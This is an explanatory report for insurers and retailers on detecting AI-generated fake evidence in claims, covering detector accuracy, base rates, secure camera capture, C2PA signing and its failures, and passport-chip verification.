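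He can also avoid the watermark from the start. People can download several capable models, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, and run them outside the controls of a hosted service. European transparency rules for AI-generated content took effect in August 2026 and should encourage more companies to mark their output, but someone running a downloaded model can leave the mark out. A file without a watermark may therefore be a photograph, an image generated without a mark, or a marked image that has lost its mark.

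A watermark is strong evidence that a file has passed through an AI model, but not that the damage is false. A customer who asks an AI tool to brighten a dark photograph of a real dent may get back a file with the same watermark as an image of an invented dent. The insurer should ask her for the original photograph.

### Traces in the pixels

A camera's sensor, lens and file compression leave faint, regular patterns in its pictures. If someone pastes a crack into a photograph, the patterns around it may not match the rest. Forensic software looks for such mismatches. A classifier instead learns from many pictures labelled genuine or generated, then gives each new picture a score, usually between 0 and 1. The institution sets a threshold and treats pictures that score above it as suspicious.

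Classifiers are most accurate on images from generators similar to those they were trained on. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (November 2026) tested 12 detectors, some as released and others retrained for the study, on images from 33 generators not used in their training. The best detector was 99.7% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022. On OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, accuracy ranged from 49% to 76%, where random guessing would score 50%.

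Fakes that people have actually used are also harder to detect than laboratory examples. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten classifiers on 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for false news stories, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. On average, the classifiers caught 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine photographs. One classifier's accuracy, with genuine and fake images weighted equally, averaged 95% on eight earlier tests but was 61% on this one.

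Small edits were the hardest to detect. One image, reportedly used as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared, was a real photograph of a building from which an AI tool had removed two parked vehicles. None of the 24 detectors and AI models in the study both accepted the original and rejected the edit. For 17 of the 20 edited pictures that Yu and colleagues could pair with an original, most of the 24 accepted both versions. An insurer faces the same problem with a photo in which only the bumper has been edited, because nearly every pixel comes from a real photograph of the right car.

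Ordinary handling removes many of the traces. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) put genuine and generated pictures through random sequences of up to five changes, such as blurring, compression and resizing. After processing, the best ready-made conventional detector gave a random fake a higher score than a random genuine picture 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best one retrained on their pictures did so 75% of the time. Repeated compression made detection worse even at its mildest setting.

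*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested the effects of sending 20,000 pictures through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, WeChat and Telegram between two and six times, and of printing pictures or showing them on a screen and capturing them again. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) reports that, on these pictures, two specialised detectors caught under 1% of the fakes, while a simple classifier built on a newer general-purpose vision model was about 72% accurate. A picture that a customer uploads once will be degraded less than one sent through six messages, but the insurer's own website may compress it before the detector runs. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) reports that one detector can give very different scores to different copies of the same image, so the insurer should run its detector on the file exactly as the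 customer sent it.

A detector's training pictures can matter as much as its design. *SSAFE* (2026) trained the same detector on several collections of pictures. Trained on one collection, it caught every picture from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 but also wrongly flagged 70% of genuine photographs. Trained on a carefully chosen set of 10,000 pictures, it caught 94% and wrongly flagged under 2%. A supplier's advertised catch rate is therefore of little use to a buyer without the matching false-alarm rate.

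A detector can also learn to separate real pictures from fakes by how the files were compressed. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that when genuine and generated training pictures had different compression histories, detectors' errors tracked those histories. If an insurer trains a detector on customers' photographs saved as JPEG files and fakes saved as PNG files, it may learn to recognise PNG files rather than fakes. Compression is also a problem for documents. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on GPT-Image-2 pictures containing a lot of text, and found that JPEG compression hurt the best detector more than blurring or shrinking did.

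### General-purpose AI models

Multimodal models, such as recent versions of GPT and Gemini, accept pictures as well as text, so staff can ask one whether a photograph looks real and why. Tan and colleagues tested four of these models on the kind of evidence that shops and insurers receive. They collected 200 genuine photographs in ten categories, including car damage, spoiled food, torn clothing and receipts. They used six image generators to imitate each photograph, producing 1,200 fakes.

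The four models accepted every genuine photograph but caught 32% to 58% of the fakes. On average, they caught 98% of pictures from the generator that was easiest to detect and 6% from the hardest, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. Three older specialised detectors did worse, and one caught none of the 1,200 fakes.

The 200 genuine photographs are too few to measure a low error rate, even though none was wrongly flagged. By the rule for a clean sample of claims, three divided by the sample size, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, an insurer with 100,000 genuine claims would wrongly flag 1,500 of them.

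Newer models do better. In Yu and colleagues' test, eight general-purpose models caught an average of 52% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of them, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. But some of this success came from information that a claim photograph wouldn't offer. One model rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived the fire, but no model has similar background information about whether a customer's vase arrived broken. Another rejected a picture of a train because it carried a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and accepted the same picture once the researchers had cropped the watermark out.

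The models' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence five out of seven, but 29% of the time when it rated it seven. Asking several models doesn't help much either. All four missed the same 39% of Tan and colleagues' fakes. If their errors had been unrelated, all four would have missed about 10%.

Staff shouldn't upload claim photographs to whichever free detection tool they find online. Milliman warns that many detection tools require insurers to upload sensitive customer data.

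### Human review

People are poor at this task too, even those with relevant experience. Milliman's researchers showed participants 20 pictures of cars with damage such as flat tyres, hail dents and broken mirrors, and asked which were real. Niels van der Laan, a partner at Milliman, said in an interview with the Dutch Association of Insurers that the average score was 46%, with no significant difference by age or by experience with AI and fraud detection. Milliman's summary gives the accuracy as 50% and says that experienced professionals did no better than chance. Participants had none of the other information an adjuster would normally have, such as the policy, the repair bill and the claimant's account, so the quiz measures only how well people judge pictures.

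Tan and colleagues asked 136 people without forensic training to judge ten genuine and ten generated pictures each. They were right 64.8% of the time, missed 35% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 36% of the genuine pictures. They did no better than chance on pictures from the two best generators. Slower answers were less accurate (61% for the slowest fifth, 72% for the fastest), probably because people take longer over hard pictures. Practice within the session made no difference. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) found 54% accuracy on portraits and little improvement when people repeated the test.

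Participants misjudged real receipts most often, wrongly rejecting 51% of them. They often pointed to creases, warping or uneven lettering, which are normal on thermal paper. Training staff to look for odd text could lead to more of these errors.

People are better than models at noticing that a scene makes no sense. All four models accepted a generated picture of burnt toast served with freshly cut tomatoes, but one participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. Van der Laan gives the example of a broken wing mirror whose reflection showed the mirror intact. People and models also make different mistakes: most people were right and most models wrong on 19% of the pictures, and the reverse was true on 10%. Both were wrong on another 15%. A reviewer will probably do better to ask whether the picture fits the claim than to zoom in on the pixels. In Verisk's survey,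 44% of insurers still relied on manual review to catch digital fraud, and half of those required it for every submission.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, 1% of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine claims. The detector will flag 900 fake claims and 4,950 genuine ones, so only about 15% of the flagged claims will be fake.

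The detector is working as expected, but genuine claims outnumber fakes 99 to 1, so its small error rate on genuine claims produces more flags than its high catch rate on fakes. The share of submissions that are fake is called the base rate. If the base rate is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same detector catches 90 fakes and wrongly flags 4,995 genuine claims, so under 2% of its flags are correct.

The table repeats the calculation using Yu and colleagues' test results for two detectors. B-Free was the most accurate of the ten classifiers they tested when genuine and fake pictures counted equally, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best general-purpose model.

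| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine files wrongly flagged | Flags that are right, 1% fake | Flags that are right, 0.1% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 15% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 1.6% | 28% | 3.7% |
| B-Free | 36% | 3.1% | 10% | 1.1% |

Gemini's flags are more often right than the example detector's, although it misses four times as many fakes. When fakes are rare, reducing false alarms makes a detector's flags much more reliable than catching more fakes does. If 0.1% of files are fake, a detector that catches 90% of them can wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 genuine files if half its flags are to be right.

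A second check on the flagged claims helps a great deal, because 15% of them are fake, compared with 1% of all claims. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first's, it would leave 1,058 flags, 77% of them correct. Another AI model looking at the same picture won't achieve this, as the four models' shared mistakes show, but a call to the repairer might.

### Setting the threshold by payout

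Lowering a detector's threshold catches more fakes but also flags more honest people. Suppliers often set it at 0.5, which has no special meaning. In Gushchin and colleagues' tests, one detector scored a certain generator's fakes higher than genuine pictures 92% of the time, but caught only 35% of those fakes at a threshold of 0.5. An institution should choose its own threshold by testing the detector on claims it has confirmed as genuine and on new fakes sent through its own upload system.

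The right threshold depends on the payout. Suppose following up a flag costs £15, including staff time and the delay to an honest customer, and always reveals whether the claim is false. Following up is worthwhile when the payout multiplied by the chance that the claim is false exceeds £15. Suppose also that the detector has a strict setting, which catches 50% of fakes and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine files, compared with 90% and 5% for the loose setting.

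With 1% of claims fake, the strict setting raises 995 flags and about half are right, so they are worth following up for payouts above about £30. Switching to the loose setting adds 4,855 flags, but only 400 of them, or 8%, are right, so the extra flags are worth following up only for payouts above about £180. The insurer should ignore flags on claims below £30, use the strict setting from £30 to £180, and use the loose setting above £180. If only 0.1% of claims are fake, the two boundaries rise to about £165 and £1,700.

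Claims the detector doesn't flag also carry some risk. At a base rate of 1%, the loose setting leaves 100 fakes among 94,150 unflagged claims, so a £15 check would pay for itself on claims above about £14,000. Very large claims should therefore get other checks even when the detector doesn't flag them.

These boundaries leave out deterrence. If cheats learn that nobody follows up flags on claims below £30, they will send claims for £29, so the insurer should follow up a few small claims at random. The calculation also counts every fake file as a false claim, but some customers with real losses will have replaced a lost receipt with a generated one.

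### How drift shows

A detector's accuracy changes as generators and cameras change, which engineers call drift. Detectors tend to flag fewer files as new generators appear. *Fusion Under Component Failure* describes a common pattern in which a detector classifies anything unfamiliar as genuine, including pictures from generators it wasn't trained on. A manager who sees fewer flags may conclude that fraud is falling.

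New phones can cause the opposite error. If a popular phone starts sharpening its photos in an unusual way, a detector may begin to flag genuine photos from it. The insurer will see more flags, mostly on photos from that model, while follow-up checks find few fakes.

To tell these changes from a real change in fraud, the insurer can make a set of fakes each month with the newest generators and send them through its own upload system. It should also keep an older set. If the detector still catches 80% of last year's fakes but only 30% of this month's, it needs retraining. The insurer can measure the current rate of false alarms by running the detector each month on new claims that inspection has confirmed as genuine. It can also inspect a random sample of unflagged claims to find out whether cheats are using methods that its own fakes don't cover.

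### Genuine photographs with a false story

Suppose hail dented a car in 2023 and the owner never repaired it. He buys insurance in 2026, waits for a storm, and submits the photograph he took three years earlier. Even a perfect AI detector would correctly classify the photograph as genuine, and the insurer would pay a false claim.

A detector checks how a picture was made, but the claim depends on when the damage happened. Yu and colleagues left real photographs with false dates out of their collection of fakes because such pictures can support a false story without any AI. If an owner submits a 2023 photograph of old dents as evidence of new damage, metadata may reveal the date unless he has changed it, and image matching may find the picture if he posted it online at the time. He can defeat both checks by taking a new photograph of the old dents.

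Customers can also submit generated evidence before they make a claim. Van der Laan describes an owner who uses AI to make a badly damaged car look new in the pictures he sends when buying comprehensive cover, and later claims for the damage. The photographs in the claim are real, so an insurer that runs its detector only on claims would miss the fake ones in the application. Van der Laan suggests that this may be a greater risk in the Dutch market than fake damage in a claim.

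### The case for detection

Detection software requires no extra work from the claimant. An elderly customer with an old phone doesn't need to install an app, take another picture or wait at home for an inspector, and she need not know the software ran unless it flags her claim. The software can check every file for very little money, including those for refunds too small to justify an inspection. Even an imperfect detector can deter people if the penalty for getting caught is high enough. By the formula for when a fake pays, if fakes are free to make and the detector catches 60% of them, a fake £150 claim is unprofitable once the average penalty reaches £100.

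These checks also work on files the institution already has. An insurer can't go back and ask last year's claimants to photograph their cars through a secure app, but it can run a new detector or watermark reader on last year's pictures. That could expose a group that has been sending similar fakes for months and show how many fakes the old detector missed.

Sharing data improves detection, as the retrained detectors in *REALIS* show. A retailer that sees two confirmed fakes a month has too few to train a detector, but 500 such retailers could pool 12,000 a year. Sharing helps matching more directly, because once one insurer adds a picture to a shared database, every other insurer can recognise it. A photograph that passed every check in March may turn up at another insurer in October, and the match would give both insurers a reason to review their claims.

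## Securing a photograph or video as it is taken

An institution can control how the claimant takes a picture, so that the file comes straight from a camera it has some reason to trust. Detection, by contrast, has to work with a file that could have come from anywhere. In this controlled approach, called capture-time attestation, the device or app makes a signed record of the time and device as it takes the picture. The recipient can use that record to check that nobody has changed the picture since.

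### How a secure capture app works

Suppose a driver reports a dented door and her insurer asks for photographs through its own app. The app opens the camera and doesn't let her choose a picture from the phone's gallery, so she can't send one she saved earlier or downloaded. By itself, this stops only the least determined cheats, because the insurer can't tell whether the data reaching its server came from the app. Someone could write a program that imitates the app and uploads any picture.

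The phone therefore has to show the server that it is a real phone running the real app. Many recent phones contain a secure chip that can create a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The chip signs data with the private key, which never leaves it. Anyone who has the public key can check a signature but can't produce one. The phone also supplies a certificate, a signed statement about the key and where it came from. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google can use this to tell whether an Android phone is a genuine physical device, whether it started up in a certified version of Android, how recently it received security updates, which app asked for the key, and whether the secure chip holds the key. Apple offers developers a similar service for iPhone apps.

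When the driver presses the shutter, the app calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel changes. The chip signs the hash together with the time, the phone's location and a random number that the insurer's server sent a moment earlier. The server recalculates the hash from the picture it received and uses the public key to check the signature. It traces the certificate back to a company it trusts and checks that the company has not withdrawn it. It also checks the random number, because otherwise a cheat could send the same signed package again for another claim.

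If someone edits a crack into an image after the chip has signed it, the two hashes won't match. Compressing the file in a messaging app also causes a mismatch. The check either passes or fails, so there is no threshold to set.

The weak point is the stage before signing, when the picture passes from the camera's sensor through the phone's software to the app. An owner who has removed the phone maker's security restrictions may be able to insert a false picture at this stage and have the chip sign it. Biometric Update's *Not an iPhone issue* points out that such injection attacks work on any brand of phone once it has been compromised, and on desktop computers with virtual webcams. Attestation is meant to expose a compromised phone, but these checks are much weaker on a web page, so an insurer that accepts pictures that way loses most of the protection.

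The server can establish when the chip signed the picture without relying on the phone's clock. If it sends the random number at 14:02 and receives the signed picture at 14:05, the chip must have signed between those times. The server cannot check location this way. The phone works out its location from satellite and wireless signals, and software can falsify the result, so the signature shows only which location the phone reported.

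### The C2PA standard

An insurer with its own app can design its own signed record, but pictures from a phone's ordinary camera need a format that any recipient can read. The main one is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Google and Sony. A C2PA record, which companies market as Content Credentials, is stored in the file and lists how a device or program made the picture. Each program that later edits the picture can add a signed entry, so a recipient may see that somebody cropped a photograph on Tuesday and used an AI tool on it on Wednesday.

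The coalition also grades products by how well they protect their signing keys. According to Lynch and Hanna, Google's Pixel Camera app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest level the coalition had defined by September 2025.

Apple (2026), which has built a rival system, objects that C2PA signs a picture only after the phone's software has processed it, and that a failure anywhere in the chain of edits can go unnoticed. An insurer can avoid much of the problem with edits because it doesn't need edited pictures. It can require files whose record shows a camera capture with no later changes, and ask for the original when somebody has cropped or brightened a picture.

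### Phones and cameras that sign pictures in late 2026

Google's Pixel 10 phones attach a C2PA record to every JPEG photograph taken with the built-in camera app. Jetstream's *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) reports that Google announced signed video for the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 in May 2026. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* reports that Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds records only to pictures created or edited with AI, so an ordinary photograph of a dent taken on that phone is unsigned.

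Leica, Canon, Fujifilm, Panasonic and Sony sell C2PA-capable cameras, mostly to keen or professional photographers. SoftwareSeni, a software company, says most cameras that sign pictures don't attach a trusted timestamp. Sony opened its verification service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, as Pageau (2026) reports in *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*. The signing licence costs $24.99 a year, and shoppers are unlikely to buy one just in case an item arrives broken.

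Apple's Reference Image system, which arrived in September 2026 with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, signs images earlier than the other systems do. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each camera sensor creates its own private key in the factory. When the owner switches to Reference mode, the camera restarts in a state where it can't alter the pixels, and the sensor signs them before they reach the phone's main software. A false picture inserted after the sensor would therefore lack a valid signature. The owner can later have Apple's servers turn the signed raw data into a viewable picture, which carries Apple's own signature.

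Apple also records a time range for each picture. The phone collects a signed time token from Apple about every 15 minutes and attaches the latest one to the picture, then fetches another after the shot. If the tokens read 14:00 and 14:06, the owner took the picture between those times. If a storm cuts off the phone's connection for two days, the range may be two days wide.

Few claimants will have such a picture, because the phones start at $1,199 and owners have to opt in to the feature (Apple, 2026). At launch, the feature was unavailable in China, and the new phones couldn't take reference images in the European Union. An insurer's own app can use the secure hardware in many ordinary phones, so it is the practical choice for claims today.

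### What a valid signature leaves open

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* page says that the service verifies how a photograph was made, but not whether claims about what it shows are true.

The simplest way around a secure camera is to point it at a screen. A cheat displays a generated picture of his car with a cracked bumper on a television, opens the insurer's app and photographs the television. The phone, app, time and signature are genuine. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection to Apple's system within days. Apple runs an additional fraud check on the sensor data, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the check looks for pictures of screens.

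Sony's cameras record whether the subject was three-dimensional. Phones with depth sensors can do something similar, although results vary between phones and many cheap ones lack the sensor. A short video taken while walking around the car also helps, because the near wing should shift relative to the far one, whereas in a picture on a television they move together. Neither method helps much with a receipt or bank statement, because the document is as flat as the screen.

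No camera can expose staged damage, because the damage is real, but the cheat has to damage the item to stage it. A shopper who smashes a £150 vase to claim a refund gets his money back but no longer has the vase, so he would do better to photograph a screen showing a fake picture of it broken. The owner of an old car can dent it with a hammer, collect £800 and live with the dent. Secure capture therefore protects refunds, where the cheat usually wants to keep the goods, better than it protects cash payments for damage that the owner doesn't mind. Refunds are still exposed when the damage is easy to undo, since a shopper can unpick a seam, photograph it and sew it up again.

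A signature also doesn't show when the damage happened, so the owner with the 2023 hail dents can still photograph them again. The insurer can address this by asking for secured pictures when it sells the policy. A dent that appears in the claim but not in those pictures must have happened in between. The same step stops an applicant from using AI to make a damaged car look new. It takes a lot of customers' time, though. If 5% of policyholders claim in a given year, 20 people have to photograph their cars for each one who claims.

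### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Signing systems have already failed in practice. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera, writing that it hoped to protect people and businesses from falsified images. By 4 September Nikon had confirmed a serious fault.

Adam Horshack, a photographer, found that the Nikon Z6 III would sign a picture it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes the method. He inserted a memory card that held a raw photograph from another camera, one that doesn't sign its pictures. He used the Z6 III's multiple exposure mode, which blends two shots into one picture, and chose the file on the card as the first shot. He took the second with the lens cap on, so it was black and added nothing. The camera signed the result, which passed the check on the industry's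 public verification website.

That first picture was a photograph of a screenshot. Horshack then wrote software to convert any digital image into Nikon's raw format, and got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The camera's design let an outside picture reach the signing step, so he did not have to break the cryptography, as heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out.

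Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. In an email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, it told customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of origin. Honest photographers lost their proof too, because nobody could tell from a signature which pictures had gone through the faulty mode.

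Cameras that already held a certificate could still sign pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service, which a forger would avoid doing. The common checking tools also didn't look up withdrawn certificates unless somebody changed a setting, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). With the setting on, Horshack's pictures correctly failed the check, and he asked one tool's developers to turn the lookup on by default. Nikon's service was still unavailable a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

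An insurer that relies on other companies' signatures should therefore test whether its own software rejects a withdrawn certificate, because the supplier may have left that check turned off. It should also keep the complete signed file for each claim. If a camera maker withdraws certificates in June, the insurer can then recheck claims it paid in March, which would be impossible if it had stored only a smaller copy and the word "verified". A withdrawn certificate is a reason to recheck a claim, but it is only weak evidence against the claimant, who may just own a camera affected by the withdrawal.

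Apple planned for such failures by making it possible to withdraw a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor, according to a passage from its paper quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). If the fault lies in particular sensors, this would affect far fewer honest people than cancelling a whole model's certificates.

### Live video and random prompts

Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that during a live video inspection the adjuster direct the claimant to pan, zoom and capture particular features. The adjuster might ask a car owner to start at the number plate, walk to the damaged door without interrupting the video, lay a coin beside the dent and open the door to show the inside of the panel.

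One continuous shot from the plate to the dent shows that the dent is on that car, which a set of separate photographs can't do. A cheat can also spend an evening generating still pictures and send the best one, but on a video call he has to respond within seconds to requests he couldn't predict. This may be why the customers in the earlier cases of the torn sheets and the cracked mug went quiet or withdrew when a seller asked for video.

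On a live video call, the adjuster still can't tell when the dent was made. The call will also protect less well against generated pictures as software gets better at altering live video, and a skilled cheat may feed the altered video into the call through a virtual camera. Debevoise gives FaceTime as an example of a suitable service, but an ordinary video call doesn't let the insurer check whether the pictures come from a real camera. If the insurer runs the call inside its own app, it can check the phone first.

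Calls also take staff time. Suppose a ten-minute call and five minutes of arranging it cost £3.75 in wages, and the call catches 80% of false claims. If 5% of claims are false, a call saves more than it costs, on average, for payouts above about £94. If only 0.5% are false, that threshold rises to about £940. Customers also need to be free during working hours and have a good enough connection, and those who are deaf or speak little English may need an interpreter.

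Software can give random instructions without an employee. Suppose an identity app can ask for six movements, such as turning left or blinking, and requests three different ones in random order. There are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences, so a video recorded in advance has a one in 120 chance of matching. Ten attempts raise the chance of at least one match to about 8%, which is a reason to limit retries. These odds apply only to recordings. Software that animates a stolen face in real time can follow any sequence, so the prompts test only whether it does so quickly and smoothly enough.

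*Is AI outsmarting you?* (2026), from Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, reports that random prompts can cut successful fraud attempts to well below 0.1% in controlled deployments. Like other suppliers' figures, this one depends on Entrust knowing which attempts succeeded. The paper also recommends securing the capture by using a dedicated app rather than a web page, blocking file uploads and allowing few retries.

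### What the standards for injection attacks test

Suppliers often advertise that a laboratory has tested their liveness check under ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for presentation attacks, such as masks or screens shown to the camera. Entrust acknowledges that the standard was not designed for injection attacks. A product can therefore get a perfect score and still accept a deepfake fed through a virtual camera.

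Under CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, a laboratory tests a system by trying to insert false pictures or video into it. The laboratory has to consider both how the material gets in, such as through a virtual camera or a program that imitates a phone, and what the material is, such as a face swap. A system might block every virtual camera its supplier knows about and still accept a good deepfake that arrives by another route.

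SP 800-63-4, the digital identity guidelines that the US standards agency NIST finalised in 2025, sets requirements for services that check identities for federal agencies. For remote checks, these services must use technical controls that increase confidence that the pictures come from a real sensor, and must also examine the pictures for signs of forgery. NIST doesn't certify products against the guidelines, so a supplier that advertises "NIST compliance" should be able to say who assessed it.

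Passing a test is good evidence that the tested version resists the attacks the laboratory tried. If 300 attempts all failed, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1% (three divided by the number of attempts). Even that rate is too high if a gang can retry freely. The test also can't cover attack tools written after it. A buyer should ask for the test date, the software version, the number of attempts, and whether the laboratory tested the web page as well as the app. Entrust calls such standards minimum foundations, which seems right.

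The buyer should also ask how many genuine people the product rejected, and check what the supplier means by its abbreviations. In the ISO standard, APCER is the rate at which a system accepts attacks and BPCER is the rate at which it rejects genuine people. Entrust's paper, however, uses BPCER for missed fraud. Under the ISO definition, a low BPCER means only that the product rarely rejects genuine people, but a manager could mistake it for proof of security.

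### Who can't use secure capture

An app that needs a recent phone shuts out honest customers who have no smartphone, or whose old model lacks a secure chip or no longer receives security updates. But if an insurer accepts any phone, cheats can choose an old model with known faults. Some people replace the standard version of Android for privacy reasons, and their phones may fail the check for a certified system even when their claims are honest.

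Claimants may also take their photographs before they know they need the app. A driver photographs her car at the roadside with her ordinary camera before a lorry tows it away, and a shopper photographs rotten fruit and throws it out before he reads the instructions. Their best evidence is in the phone's gallery, and the app doesn't accept files from there. The insurer or retailer should accept these files as ordinary remote evidence and check them in other ways, because refusing them would mean rejecting true claims supported by photographs taken at the time.

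Secure capture also collects more information about people. A record of time and place can reveal that a customer was in hospital or at somebody else's house, so the insurer should ask for location only when a claim depends on it. Google uses each signing certificate for a single picture, and Apple signs all reference images with the same company signature, so that outsiders can't link two pictures to one phone. This protects photographers who publish anonymously, but it also prevents an insurer from using those signatures to notice that one phone has photographed the damage in 40 claims. The insurer's own app can catch this by keeping a constant key for each phone, though that gives customers somewhat less privacy.

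The institution also comes to depend on a few companies. Apple's servers have to develop every reference image, and Google decides which phones and apps receive its certificates. If either changes its rules, some of an insurer's customers may no longer be able to claim. An institution can limit this risk by offering another way to submit evidence, which it needs anyway for people without suitable phones.

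Most honest files will carry no signature for years. Google says on its Google Photos help page that Content Credentials aren't available for every photo or video. Suppose an insurer accepts pictures from any camera and receives 100,000 claims, 1% of them fake and all the fakes unsigned. If 10% of honest customers send signed files, the insurer receives 89,100 honest unsigned files and 1,000 fakes, so an unsigned file has a 1.1% chance of being fake, hardly more than the 1% for all claims. Even if 95% of honest customers send signed files, 4,950 don't, and about five in six unsigned files are still honest.

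### California's rules for cameras

A 2025 California law, AB 853, should shorten this period. It applies to companies that make devices for recording pictures, video or sound, including phones and voice recorders (Mayer Brown, 2025). Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3*, any such device that a company first produces for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028 must, where technically feasible, embed a hidden record by default. The record gives the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date.

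Other parts of the law start a year earlier, on 1 January 2027. Large online platforms will have to detect provenance data and show it to users, according to the National Law Review. Sites that host AI models mustn't knowingly offer systems that leave out the disclosures the state requires, according to the text of California's act. A cheat who downloaded an image model before then, or who gets one from a site that ignores the law, can still make unmarked pictures.

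The camera rule will take a long time to affect claims. It appears to exempt models already on sale before 2028. Even if every phone sold from January 2028 complied and people kept phones for four years, only half of the phones in use would comply by the start of 2030. The required information doesn't include location or whether the camera was pointed at a screen. Phone makers sell similar models in many places, so the rule's effects may well spread beyond California, but an insurer elsewhere can't rely on that happening by any particular date.

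### Secure capture compared with detection

| | Detection | Secure capture |
|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | A file probably came from an AI model, or matches an earlier picture | A particular kind of device made this file within a known period, and nobody has changed it since |
| What neither can establish | Who or what caused the damage | Who or what caused the damage |
| Usual failure | It misses new generators and flags some honest pictures | It accepts a picture of a screen, or a fault lets outsiders sign false files |
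| How the institution finds out | Slowly, by testing new fakes and inspecting claims | Often suddenly, when somebody publishes a fault |
| Who bears the cost | The institution, and honest people it wrongly flags | Every claimant, and above all those without a suitable phone |
| Effect of better image models | Accuracy falls until the supplier retrains | Signatures hold, but pictures of screens and altered live video become more convincing |

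The costs depend on how many people can't use the app. For the same 100,000 claims with 1,000 fakes, suppose that checking a claim by other means costs £15 and always reveals a fake. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general-purpose model in the earlier comparison, would flag 600 of the fakes and 1,584 honest claims, and checking these would cost about £33,000. If the insurer instead requires its app and 8% of honest customers can't use it, they and all 1,000 cheats would ask to claim without it. The insurer would then have to check 8,920 claims, at a cost of about £134,000.

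The app costs about £101,000 more in checks and exposes 400 more fakes, or roughly £250 for each, so it is worth having only if the average false claim is more than £250. This leaves out the price of the app and customers' time. It also assumes that no cheat photographs a screen and that the insurer checks everyone who claims without the app. If the insurer pays those claims on an emailed photograph, cheats will avoid the app by saying they have no smartphone.

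The insurer can also run a detector on the signed pictures, but this adds little against the main weakness of secure capture, which is that a cheat can photograph a fake image on a screen. The new photograph has a genuine signature and has lost many of the traces that detectors look for. For claims large enough to attract that much effort, the insurer would do better to spend its money on a walk-round video, or on checking whether the camera was pointed at a flat surface, than on a detector.

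## Getting the fact from a record the claimant does not control

Even a properly signed photograph shows only what the claimant chose to put in front of the camera. An institution can often avoid relying on the photograph by asking an organisation that already has the fact on record. The passport office knows whether it issued a passport, an employer knows what it paid, and a courier knows what a parcel weighed. Image models are little help in faking these records, because a cheat would have to change an entry in somebody else's system.

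Some cheats can get paid without changing the record themselves, by using the identity of a person whose record is genuine or by sharing the money with whoever keeps the record. Records also contain accidental errors, which can make an honest claimant lose her payment.

### Passport chips

Most modern passports contain a chip that a phone can read from a few centimetres away. The chip holds an issuer-signed credential, which is data carrying the issuing authority's cryptographic signature. An app reading the chip first photographs the printed lines at the bottom of the photo page to get the passport number, date of birth and expiry date, which unlock the chip. The lock stops a stranger from reading the passport while it is in its owner's pocket.

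The chip holds the main printed details, a digital copy of the photograph and a list of hashes, one for each block of data. The issuing country signed that list with a private key when it made the passport. The app checks the signature much as an insurer's server checks a signed photograph, except that the certificate comes from the country. A forger who changes one letter of the name or swaps the photograph can't produce a valid signature for the altered data.

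An exact copy of the data would pass this test, because the signature is copied too. Many passports therefore have their own private key, which never leaves the chip. The app sends a random number for the chip to sign with that key, and a cloned chip fails because it doesn't have the key. Some passports lack this protection, so a bank should ask its supplier how the app handles them.

The app then compares the applicant's selfie with the photograph from the chip. The state vouches only for the chip photograph, so a thief with a stolen passport may still pass by using face-swapping software for the selfie. The signature also stays valid after the owner reports the passport lost, so the bank has to check for such reports separately.

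People can also deceive the passport office. Someone who obtains a genuine passport under a false name gets a chip with a valid signature. Two people can apply with a photograph that blends their faces, and either of them may later match the chip. If a man opens an account with his own passport and then rents it out, none of the records are false.

### Mobile driving licences

A mobile driving licence uses the same kind of signature, but the licensing authority issues the licence to the holder's phone. The authority combines each detail, such as the name or date of birth, with a random number and hashes the result, so that nobody can guess the detail from the hash. It then signs the list of hashes. To buy alcohol, the holder can send a shop only the entry confirming that she is over 18, with its random number. The shop recalculates the hash and finds it on the signed list, without learning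 her address.

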